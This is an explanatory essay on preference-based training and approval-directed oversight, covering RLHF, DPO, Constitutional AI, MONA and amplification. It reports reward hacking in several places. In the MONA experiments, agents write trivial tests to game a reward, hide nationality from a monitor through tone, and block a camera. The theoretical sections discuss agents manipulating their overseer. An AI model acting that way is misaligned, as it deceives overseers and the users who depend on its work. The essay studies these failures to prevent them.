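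Later work by Shenfeld and colleagues, which Lambert also summarises, found that the source of the answers accounted for the difference in forgetting. The work separately tested the effect of pushing down bad answers, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do because it only shows the model answers to copy, and found no discernible effect.

### Direct preference optimisation

The standard procedure has several parts that developers can replace. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts by solving the formula for the best policy for the reward instead:

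r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Z is very hard to calculate for real text, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. This leaves

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[ln(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))]))

Developers can therefore adjust the language model itself until this formula predicts the raters' choices. In the business-plan example at β = 1, flattery ends up 1.26 times as likely as in the reference and honest criticism 0.46 times as likely. The ratio of these changes is 2.72, which corresponds to the 73 per cent of raters who preferred flattery. If the comparisons are plentiful and the model can fit them, DPO has the same optimum as the longer procedure.

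With limited data, DPO and reinforcement learning can produce different results, because ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and lowers the rejected one more. Other answers then become more likely, possibly including ones that no rater compared. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters in 2023 and found that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning. Lambert interprets later comparisons as showing that DPO does slightly worse.

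### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged and instead samples n answers, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. For the raters who like good news, taking the best of four replies to the business plan gives honest criticism 13 per cent of the time, flattery 53 per cent and invented evidence 34 per cent. With 16 samples, at least one is likely to contain invented evidence, and the method returns such a reply 81 per cent of the time. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so raising the score of invented evidence from 3 to 30 would not change these percentages. Under the KL-penalised objective, the same increase would make the model invent evidence in almost every reply.

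Developers can also fine-tune the model on the winning answers, a method called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful versions have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. The final step is ordinary prediction training, but a reward model has picked the examples from the model's own answers, so the model learns to imitate the ones raters would like better.

### Ratings from an AI

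A third change replaces the human rater with a language model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles for the model to apply. First, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, often several times. Developers fine-tune on the final versions. Then a model uses some of the principles to pick the better of two answers. These choices replace human comparisons, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

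For the business plan, a principle that favours truthful answers could rank honest criticism first even if most people would prefer good news. That works only if the rating model can detect that the evidence is invented. People still influence the result through the principles, but nobody has approved of the individual answers.

Cost is a large part of the appeal of AI ratings. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. He describes human ratings as noisy but low in bias, and AI ratings as less noisy but more biased. Bias is the more serious problem for this kind of training because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A consistent preference for longer answers, for example, becomes part of the reward, and the policy shifts towards longer answers. Studies have also found that language models favour their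 own answers over those of other models.

Since late 2024, developers have made more use of rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest museum artefacts. It requires exactly five artefacts and also includes engaging language as a criterion. A program could count the artefacts, but judging the language is a matter of opinion, so a single score can mix outcome reward with approval.

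### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

All of these methods are still in use, according to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, and most RLHF systems still have a KL penalty. Anthropic still trains with a constitution, which it has updated. The more expensive tiers of chat services use methods closely related to best-of-n, with extra computation for each answer. NVIDIA's recent Nemotron models combine human and AI ratings with reinforcement learning. The companies behind the leading models do not publish their full methods, so more is publicly known about open models.

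DPO is common in those open models because it is simple and takes little compute, and many of the comparisons it trains on no longer involve a person. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, the preferred answers came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, so the labels reflect which model wrote each answer. Rafailov and colleagues derived the training formula for human preferences, but here it rewards resemblance to the larger Qwen model where the two Qwen models differ.

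## Rating each action instead of its results

A chat assistant usually gets a rating for a reply as soon as it finishes writing. An agent that works through many steps can also influence the ratings it will get later. It may do this by laying good groundwork, but also by making its work harder to check or changing what the rater believes. Whether training rewards this influence depends on which ratings count towards each action.

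### A high rating now or high ratings later

An agent that wants high ratings later chooses the action

a* = argmax E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T | a]

where argmax picks out the action with the highest value, and R₁ to R_T are the ratings the overseer will actually give if the agent takes action a. Christiano's Arthur instead chooses

a* = argmax E[V(a)]

where V(a) is Hugh's considered rating of action a. Arthur takes an expected value because he is unsure what Hugh would say.

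Christiano gave a simple case in which the two rules disagree. Action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2. Action Y has no such effect, but Hugh always rates it 0.1 higher than X. Suppose he usually rates X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6. An agent that maximises the rating it receives takes X, because Hugh will then give it 0.7. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same mood, and takes Y because it rates higher in any mood.

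In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur's choice depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. Arthur can drive across a bridge or take a longer route. He thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so Arthur accepts a small risk of disaster to save a few minutes. If Hugh instead gives an unnecessary detour 0.995 and reserves 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has just over 0.995, so Arthur takes it. Hugh could also give crossing a low rating even when the bridge is sound, because Arthur had no way to know it was.

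The overseer's job is much easier if he rates actions by what the AI knew. Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to judge which box is the better guess given the AI's evidence, not find out where the diamond is. Judging whether a whole future is good could require far more knowledge than anyone has.

Arthur can still have a reason to manipulate Hugh under this rule. A reader asked Christiano what would happen if Arthur found an argument that would take over Hugh's mind and make him approve of everything Arthur did. Christiano replied that four ratings matter. The numbers below are invented to illustrate his answer.

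| Action | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from Hugh after manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0 |
| Manipulate Hugh | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximises its next rating manipulates Hugh, because doing so gets a rating of 1 instead of 0.6. Arthur compares ratings within each column, weighted by the probability p that someone will have manipulated Hugh by the time he gives the rating. Doing nothing has an expected rating of 0.6(1 − p) and manipulation has an expected rating of p, so Arthur manipulates Hugh only if p is above 0.375. But p depends partly on what Arthur expects himself to do, so believing that he will manipulate Hugh could lead him to do it.

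Christiano suggested keeping each action too small to carry out a whole takeover, and defining its rating as if the action had not happened. His *Approval-directed bootstrapping* defines the rating as what Hugh, the human overseer, would say if Arthur, the AI agent, did not take the action and someone asked Hugh about it instead. Arthur then cannot affect the rating by manipulating Hugh, but an outsider who had already manipulated Hugh still could.

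### Demski's two problems of wireheading

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) explains approval-direction as the second use of a trick developed in response to wireheading, in which an agent gets a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score.

A standard reinforcement learner predicts its future reward and acts to increase it, so it gains by tampering with the source of the reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. An "observation-utility" agent can avoid it by judging plans with its current utility function. A plan to rewrite that function to output a huge number scores badly, because the plan does nothing to raise utility as the current function measures it.

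The hard problem appears when the utility function refers to a person's opinion, because an agent that values outcomes its user will like can succeed by changing what the user likes. An approval-directed agent uses the same trick, with the person's present judgement as the evaluator. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, retold the argument in 2026 in his essay on approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics. A brainwashed overseer would rate the brainwashing plan highly, but the overseer rates it before it is carried out, and so gives it a low rating.

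Demski thought this raised two further problems. Someone has to show that a learned model of human judgement can be trusted, and the agent has to compete with systems that plan ahead for results.

### How MONA trains an agent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. MONA targets hacks that need at least two steps.

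Ordinary reinforcement learning judges the action at step i by

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If an early action makes a later reward easier to get, training makes that early action more probable, even if nobody understands why it helped.

MONA judges the same action by

rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent still carries out the whole task during training, but the developers split the record into single steps before they update the policy, so the reward from step two is not credited to step one. Training therefore encourages useful groundwork only if the overseer can see that it is useful.

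Rating actions instead of results works only if the overseer rates each action without seeing what it led to. Otherwise, the result would influence the rating.

### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of Gemini rated the tests for validity and correctness, but nobody asked it to check whether they covered the whole problem. The agent's reward for the program depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed, so it could make the reward easier to earn by writing tests that were correct but trivial.

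The test-writing reward had a tenth of the weight of the programming reward. Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 1 and lead to a program that passes 70 per cent of them, while trivial tests get 0.9 and lead to a program that passes them all. In ordinary reinforcement learning with later rewards counted in full, the thorough tests are worth 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.80 and the trivial ones 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. MONA counts only the test-writing reward at the first step, so the thorough tests score higher, at 0.1 against 0.09.

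Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the reward measured in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

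Gemini could already solve these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. This instruction made the setting artificial in an important way, and they thought it had subtly affected what Gemini explored.

Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why a model would write thorough tests if the overseer checks only correctness, since trivial tests should score as well and are easier to write. Lindner replied that the model would not start out with a tendency to write trivial tests, and MONA would not push it towards them. He also suspected that the Gemini rater had slightly favoured more comprehensive tests without being told to. He thought a human rater would do much the same, but the team had not run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. The result therefore depends on an overseer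 that at least mildly prefers thorough tests, or on a model that does not start out inclined to write trivial ones.

The second experiment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on its own summary. The monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time.

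A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In five runs of each method, the MONA agent reached about that level and the ordinary agent exceeded it, although the monitor gave almost no penalties to either. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, only the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply.

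This is good evidence that the ordinary agent used a hidden signal, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still left nationality out of the summary and conveyed it through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

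A variation on this task showed why approval must not depend on results. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of the summary with a loan decision made by a separate, unchanging copy of the model. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that copy, and the hacking returned even though training was still myopic.

The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent could push two boxes into a hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box and a penalty of 0.01 for each move. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box went in, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push in both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while a MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in one box as intended. Training with MONA also stopped this behaviour in an agent that had always blocked the camera.

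Here the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, sometimes with random noise added. The experiment shows that MONA can remove the incentive to tamper, but it gives little evidence about whether people could give approval that good. Noisier approval made the fully myopic agent less reliable. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored good performance without hacking, but planning further brought the hacking back.

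A fourth experiment, with two agents bidding in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to collude. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other but never settled on one, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

### What MONA gives up

In theory, a MONA agent can do better than an imitator. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would collect by taking over afterwards. At each step, the agent then takes the action that leaves the expert best placed to continue. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it earns at least as much expected reward as the expert, whereas a perfect imitator only matches the expert. If the approval instead reflects the best possible continuation, the agent's policy is optimal.

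The agent gives up good strategies whose value its overseer can't see in advance. AlphaGo's Move 37 is the kind of solution Leike and colleagues hoped for, but it would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA because strong players at first took it for a mistake. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They wanted the method ready for systems whose hacks people would miss.

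MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid long-term hacks. If an action that sets up a later hack happens to look good on its own, training rewards it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks.

### When the overseer's judgement fails

MONA's incentive analysis shows that the agent still gains by influencing the rating of its current action. A flattering answer can earn undeserved approval in a single step, so MONA does nothing to prevent sycophancy. Lindner told Filan that agents in the coding experiment sometimes wrote the expected answers into the program, and that the team penalised long programs to prevent this.

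Lindner argues for MONA on the grounds that an agent has fewer ways to deceive in one step than in ten. This depends on the size of a step, because one that contains an entire business plan or a large program may contain the whole deception. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but they don't know how small that is for a system much more capable than people.

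Filan also raised an objection that Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had made in 2020. To judge an action's long-term value, an overseer has to imagine what will follow, and that imagined future can be misleading. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book selling well, but doesn't realise that it will be propaganda for AI. The overseer's approval then rewards the first step of a long-term deception, even though no later reward is credited to that step.

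The overseer could get its foresight from a prediction market, which might draw on much more knowledge than one person has. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in the loan task might notice the hidden signal about nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

Byrnes estimates that useful AI work would require billions or trillions of evaluations of possible plans, far more than people could carry out. The agent would therefore have to consult a learned model of the overseer for nearly all of them, and that model could make errors that nobody had checked for.

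Demski describes a similar error in a system that learns what counts as building a bridge from examples that people have labelled. "A situation that people labelled as bridge-building" fits those examples at least as well as "a situation in which someone builds a bridge". More such examples can't separate the two, because people have labelled those as well. He suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody labels anything. That would require the AI to describe its ideas in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

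The same difficulty limits even a sincere overseer. Christiano concedes that the quality of approval-directed decisions is limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less capable. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh considers good, which may not be the best ones. When Hugh can't follow a plan, as in the nanotechnology example, he can either reject it or approve it and see what happens. Christiano accepts that rejecting every such plan would lose a large range of possible benefits. His proposed solution, amplification, lets Hugh consult AI assistants while he judges.

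### Pride as a human example

Byrnes doubts that amplification would work, but he thinks people sometimes behave like approval-directed agents. For example, a woman who prides herself on her honesty would love the approval of a mentor she admires, who also values honesty. She could probably get it by faking an honest act. But as soon as she thinks of doing so, she imagines what the mentor would think of the plan and feels uncomfortable, before she has had any chance to fool the real mentor.

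Byrnes attributes this to "Approval Reward", a hypothesised part of the brain's innate reward system that makes it pleasant to think of oneself as someone an admired person would approve of. He acknowledges that other motives may outweigh this one and the woman may cheat anyway. Her standard also depends on what she believes about her mentor, who may not be honest. Byrnes thinks the example suggests that this kind of motivation is compatible with high intelligence, and that something like it might be possible in an AI designed like the brain.

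He says he has no plan for aligning such an AI. An engineer could not learn from the example how to give a machine a trustworthy imagined overseer, or how that overseer could judge ideas the real one would not understand.

Wei Dai asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good. A living mentor can object when a student misunderstands them, but an imagined mentor has only the opinions the student gives them. Dai also doubted that this kind of pride drives much difficult work. He could not think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy motivated mainly by the imagined approval of a historical or fictional figure, and thought those working in these fields mostly wanted approval from living people.

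Byrnes answered that he was not interested in what people mainly do. He argued that if a few people sometimes hold to a standard when nobody will find out, or when those closest to them will despise them for it, then a brain can work that way and he can study how. This is a fair reply to Dai's point about motives, but it doesn't settle the question about drift. Byrnes thinks such pride grows out of a lifetime of real approval, so real approval might also correct drift, though he did not propose this as a solution.

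### Does the agent only want a good grade?

In late 2022, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that approval-directed agents have a basic flaw. Many alignment proposals combine an actor that suggests plans with a grader that evaluates them. If the actor's main motive is a high grade, a plan that causes the grader to make a mistake serves it as well as a plan that deserves the grade. Turner thought this ruled out approval-directed agents that choose from a wide range of actions.

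His objection applies even if the overseer grades plans using their present judgement. They would reject a plan they recognised as brainwashing, but a wide search could still find a harmful plan that they misjudged, as Dai had warned Shah in 2019.

Turner preferred an agent that values the goal itself. In his standard example, an agent that values diamonds has no reason to choose a plan that merely tricks its own estimate of how many diamonds it will make, but an agent that values a high estimate does.

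Shah questioned whether the distinction was clear. Turner's preferred agent, which he had sketched in code, repeatedly proposed changes to a plan, predicted the consequences and kept the changes that its diamond-valuing component rated more highly. Shah thought this looked like another search for a high score from an evaluator. Turner replied that a real grade-seeker would care about the component's output and would generate its proposals differently, because it would be looking for inputs that fooled the component.

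Turner believed this had settled much of the disagreement, but Shah did not. Shah said he had no definition of a grade-seeker that included approval-directed agents but excluded Turner's design. The closest he could find was an agent whose evaluator would endorse a search for ways to trick that evaluator. Under that definition, whether an approval-directed agent qualified depended on how it was built.

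The alternative is also risky, because training may give an agent values other than the intended ones. One participant in the debate argued that Turner had to compare this risk with the risk of a fooled grader before preferring one design. Another pointed out that an agent that avoids tricking itself still decides what counts as a trick. It might regard something its programmers would call an exploit as a clever and legitimate idea.

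Christiano proposed that Arthur also choose his internal steps by Hugh's approval, since Hugh would not approve of a search for errors in his own ratings. A reader replied that this only moved the errors to Hugh's ratings of those steps, since Hugh can also misjudge which lines of thought are safe to pursue.

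## When the human and the learner differ in ability

"Do what the person would do" is a clear instruction only if the machine can do what the person does. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a robot that can't do what its teacher does, and nobody would want its closest imitation.

### The robot that learns to fail

A person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. In the other 5 per cent, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot learning from this person can also stack the blocks, but needs ten seconds. It can fail almost exactly as the person does. The table compares two policies for the robot, treating its failures as identical to the person's.

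| Measure | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the person on one attempt | 5% | 0% |
| KL(robot‖person) | ln 20, about 3.0 nats | infinite |
| KL(person‖robot) | infinite | infinite |
| Accuracy of a perfect judge on single attempts | 97.5% | 100% |

The person fails one time in twenty, so the divergence from the person of a robot that always fails is ln(1/0.05), or ln 20. The person never stacks slowly, so the divergence is infinite for any robot with a nonzero chance of stacking slowly.

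Prediction training measures the divergence in the opposite direction, which is infinite for both policies because neither ever produces a fast stack. If each robot managed a fast stack once in a thousand attempts, and the slow stacker also failed once in a thousand, both losses would be finite, and the failing robot's would be lower by about 0.35 nats. This is because the person only ever stacks fast or fails, so apart from fast stacks, failure is the only outcome where extra probability lowers the loss.

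Adversarial imitation is slightly more lenient. A robot that fails 5 per cent of the time and otherwise stacks slowly is exactly as hard for the judge to identify as one that always fails. Training against a judge scored on correct guesses would therefore permit the more useful policy but not favour it.

Christiano concludes that a real copycat isn't guaranteed to do only what its user would do. The user shouldn't want that guarantee anyway, since it would rule out slow stacking, which the user never does. The robot's behaviour depends on how its training approximates a target it can't reach. Training on ratings handles this case easily, because a person who watches both robots will rate the slow stacker higher. Christiano considered maximising such a score a sensible fallback, but he also looked for ways to repair imitation because he wanted to avoid some of the problems with maximisation.

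Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, was not convinced that the example counted against imitation. He agreed that an imitator could fail like the robot if it had too few examples or predicted badly, but replied that a good enough approximation to ideal sequence prediction would learn every human ability it could. He thought that asking the imitator to simply solve the task amounted to wishing for a more capable safe AI.

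Cohen's reply works better for a learner that lacks data than for one that lacks ability. A predictor could correctly give a 95 per cent chance that the person will stack quickly and still control an arm that is too slow to do it. Christiano's remote-control arrangement would remove that mismatch, because the person would have to use the same slow arm. It wouldn't help if the person's choices depended on calculations that the learner can't perform.

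### Meeting halfway

One of Christiano's fixes changes what the person demonstrates. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and a judge called Eva tries to tell which attempt is whose. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass as Hugh. Hugh must complete the task every time, but otherwise tries to pass as Arthur.

Eva soon learns that anyone who stacks the blocks in three seconds is Hugh, so Hugh slows down to ten seconds to be harder to identify. Hugh always succeeds, so Eva can now identify Arthur whenever the pile collapses. Arthur's best way to fool her is to stack the blocks slowly, which is the desired behaviour.

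Christiano also considers a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star and Arthur can't learn to. If Eva identifies Hugh by his stars, Arthur may spend his training chasing stars and finish with very few points, even if he could have matched Hugh's score without them. Hugh can fix this by leaving the stars alone, and Eva then has to look for another difference. But Hugh needs to find out what Eva is relying on. If her classifier is simple, he may be able to read it directly. Otherwise, he has to experiment, or Eva has to explain her judgements. AI tools could also help him play more like Arthur, for example by letting him tell a character where to go while software controls its movements.

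Arthur can learn only what Christiano calls the intersection of his abilities and Hugh's, meaning tasks that both can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. This may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross a room, but Hugh can't teach Arthur to cross it by this method. If Hugh can't do a task, he can't demonstrate it.

Cohen thought the scheme seemed to combine the drawbacks of both approaches, or at best to be no better than imitation. It clearly does better than imitating Hugh's usual way of stacking. But once Hugh has slowed down, ordinary imitation of his new demonstrations should work as well, so most of the benefit comes from his willingness to adapt. Adapting takes a lot of work, and Christiano hoped that capable systems would predict how the exercise would end, so people would rarely have to complete it. He liked that only Hugh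 chooses actions for their effects on the world, while Arthur and Eva just play a guessing game.

### Copying the reasons along with the moves

Christiano also suggested giving the machine more to imitate. Suppose a machine learns the board game Go by predicting human moves. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and a single stone in the path, called a ladder breaker, can let the group escape. Good players can see in advance how a ladder will end, so they often don't play it out. The machine could study many games without seeing one played out, and would then find it hard to work out why a distant stone mattered.

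If the players record a reason with each move, the system can learn to predict the reason too, as a student learns from a teacher's commentary. Fine-tuning a language model on worked solutions instead of answers alone applies the same idea.

Recorded reasons can also make mistakes easier to correct. If a system abandons a group of stones because it wrongly treats them as lost, its explanation may reveal that mistake. In adversarial imitation, the judge can also use the reasons to give a low score to a complicated move that serves no goal a human player would claim to have.

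Christiano extended this to an argument between two players, Alice, who proposes a move, and Bob, who challenges it. AI systems play these roles, though a person sometimes takes one of them. Each system tries only to behave as a person would in its role, while a judge who reads the whole exchange guesses which players are human. Nobody scores the argument, but if the human players always win, losing would show that a player is an AI, so the systems have to learn to win. After training, Alice's proposal is used as the move, and Bob is no longer needed.

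Reasons can help a learner understand moves it can already make, but they can't speed up a slow robot arm or teach anything the demonstrators don't understand. A system might also learn to give a good human reason for a move it selected in some other way. Christiano himself cautioned that imitating a person may be harder than solving the problem by another method, and he didn't know when a helpful demonstrator would be enough to overcome that difficulty.

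### Building a better teacher

For tasks that no human can demonstrate, Christiano's amplification combines a person with copies of the model being trained to form a stronger teacher. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William Saunders, posting as William_S, 2019) describes the version based on imitation. Experts first show how they break problems into smaller pieces and combine the results, and a model learns to imitate each of these steps. Many copies of the model then work together on a problem, which is called amplification. Developers then train a model to produce the team's answer directly, which is called distillation. They repeat amplification and distillation with copies of the new model.

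To judge the business plan, a person might ask one copy about the size of the market, another about costs and a third about competitors, and combine their answers. Suppose the person always consults three copies. If the first model imitates one person working alone, the second imitates a person helped by three such models, and so does the work of four people. The next two models do the work of 13 and 40 people. After ten rounds of amplification, the model does the work of 88,573 people, although each round uses only one person and three copies for each question.

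These figures assume perfect copying. If an answer depends on 40 pieces of work, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, all of them will be right only about 67 per cent of the time. A team can check its own work, which may prevent errors from building up like this, but the checkers are also imperfect copies.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complained more generally that Christiano's answer to each objection dealt with part of it but seemed to make other difficulties worse. Yudkowsky could not see any single version of the plan in which all the parts worked together.

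### Imitating the team or winning its approval

Developers can train a model to imitate a team of people or to give answers that the team rates highly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares the two approaches. In imitative amplification, the model learns to give the answer that a person with access to the current model would give. In approval-based amplification, it learns to give the answer that this person would most approve of.

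Hubinger first considers what each method would produce with unlimited data and perfect training. Imitative amplification would produce the equivalent of a huge tree of people, each answering a question with help from others, who can ask for help in turn. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". These people could still make mistakes or pursue a bad policy, deliberately or by accident. But Hubinger sees good reason to hope that the result would be safe, because the people do all of the thinking and the developers can choose and instruct them.

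Approval-based amplification has a more complicated limit. Each new model learns to maximise the approval of a person who consults the previous model. A guarantee of safety would have to cover the behaviour of all these models, any of which might have learned to win undeserved approval.

The one exception is when the raters decide on their own answer first and then score only how close the model's answer comes to it. Approval-based amplification can then also have HCH as its limit. Hubinger was sceptical that this would work in practice, because the raters still see the model's answer, which might change how they think about the rating.

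He was less sure which version would be more capable. A tree of people can solve a problem only if they know how to break it into parts, and it might be unable to reproduce a sudden insight. A model trained for approval could come up with things people would not think of, but some of its arguments might be convincing but wrong. If people take years to discover such mistakes, the method will seem better than it is until they do.

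Hubinger thought ratings could make training more efficient, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one. But imitation could also provide detailed feedback if a powerful language model measured how much each answer differed from the team's.

Both plans also rely on the person and the current model to inspect the new model for signs of deception. Approval training directly rewards a model for fooling that person, so it may make the model more likely to hide things during an inspection. Approval training may also make the current model more useful to the person during the inspection, and Hubinger doesn't say which effect would be larger.

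Saunders argued that the two versions are closer than they appear. The person the model imitates could try many possible answers, ask the team to rate each one and give the one rated highest. A perfect imitator of this person would then give the same answer as a model trained for approval. Wei Dai and Rohin Shah objected that this procedure no longer sounded like imitation. Dai added that if the team searches only a little, for safety, its imitator should do the same. Saunders replied that developers could instruct people to limit their searches, but that this might be hard to do without losing much of the system's ability.

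Hubinger accepted that risk. He thought a tree of real people with careful instructions was more likely to lack ability than to be unsafe. One reader pointed out that people told to answer only simple arithmetic questions would form a perfectly safe tree, so calling the tree safe means little without some standard for what it can do. Saunders similarly expected imitation to be the safer choice for problems that people can break up and solve without a wide search, and wanted to use approval only for the rest. He worried that too many problems would need approval.

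### Why Ought moved towards approval

The research group Ought tested these ideas on people. In 2019, it switched from experiments in which participants broke down a task to experiments in which they broke down the evaluation of an expert's work. The new experiments were closer to approval-based amplification. Christiano, Saunders and Hubinger had discussed the choice by email that September, and another person in that discussion later summarised the reasons.

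Christiano's main concern was that the amplified team would become more capable than the model learning from it could ever be. Training the model to come as close as possible to the team would then give poor results, unless the developers had a sophisticated way to define "close". This is the block-stacking problem again, with the team as the fast human and the model as the slow robot. The problem is hard to avoid with amplification because every round is supposed to produce a teacher better than the student.

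The other participant in the email discussion suggested that the team could simplify its work for the model, as a teacher does for a child. The team would raise the difficulty until the model stopped learning, then go back a little and try another approach. This is much like meeting halfway and has the same limitation, because the model learns only what the team can express at the model's level. Nobody replied to the suggestion.

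Saunders said experiments with approval were more practical because they needed smaller trees of participants and let Ought use experts who knew the whole problem. He still leaned towards imitation wherever it was feasible. He also thought approval-based amplification could be made safe, but admitted he had not yet given a full argument for this.

*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) describes one of the later experiments. Ought wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was valid. This exposed some arguments for false claims, because each argument contained an implausible step. But the participants disagreed a lot, and the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Dai later remarked that the results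 did not seem very conclusive and asked whether Ought had published anything more recent.

The case for the move therefore rests mainly on Christiano's argument about mismatched ability and on convenience. Ought's experiment didn't compare approval with imitation, and it only weakly supports the idea that people can reliably evaluate an argument in separate pieces.

### Can an imitator copy the way people learn?

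A person facing a new problem can also spend years learning a subject, and then do things they couldn't do at the start. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems don't do this by default. If someone explains something to a language model in one conversation, the model will usually have no record of it in the next.

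Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation can't provide the ability to learn continually, by which he means more than remembering facts. Twenty years of work can turn a 15-year-old into a world expert, and he thinks no collection of notes could give the 15-year-old the same understanding.

Byrnes's main example is the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Suppose an imitator watches this program play Breakout for a million steps as the program gradually improves from random play. The developers then freeze the imitator's weights. Over the next ten million steps, the original program would keep improving and find strategies it had never used before, but Byrnes predicts that the imitator would not.

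The original program improves by changing its weights. The imitator, with fixed weights, has to reproduce the effect of millions of those changes using only the temporary activity inside its network as it processes input. Byrnes grants that an ideal predictor, with unlimited computing power and every possible program to choose from, could do this, but a practical model can represent only a much narrower range of processes. He thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps would lead to is to carry them out, and a system that does so is no longer merely imitating.

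Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics. But he doesn't think it can imitate how Joe learns over that month well enough to keep learning through years of work on a subject missing from its training data. This is part of his case against amplification. If their weights are fixed, even thousands of copies of Joe working as a team can't become the expert that Joe might have become.

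Several readers replied that a model can write notes. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can take to produce one token. But it can write down what it has worked out and use that text as input for the next token, so it can reason for many more steps. One reader thought a model could explain a new idea to itself in this way and then build on the explanation.

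Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then give the trained model several textbooks on the subject. He predicted that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because it has to make sense of them anew for every token it produces, using the same weights each time. Any notes it writes are just more text to make sense of in the same way. A human student would also be confused at first, but her brain would change as she studied.

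The reader agreed that the models of the time would fail this test, but he thought reinforcement learning might teach later models to write explanations they could absorb quickly, or to try another explanation when one didn't help. He also suspected that AI systems could automate a lot of AI research without learning a whole new field. According to Byrnes, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

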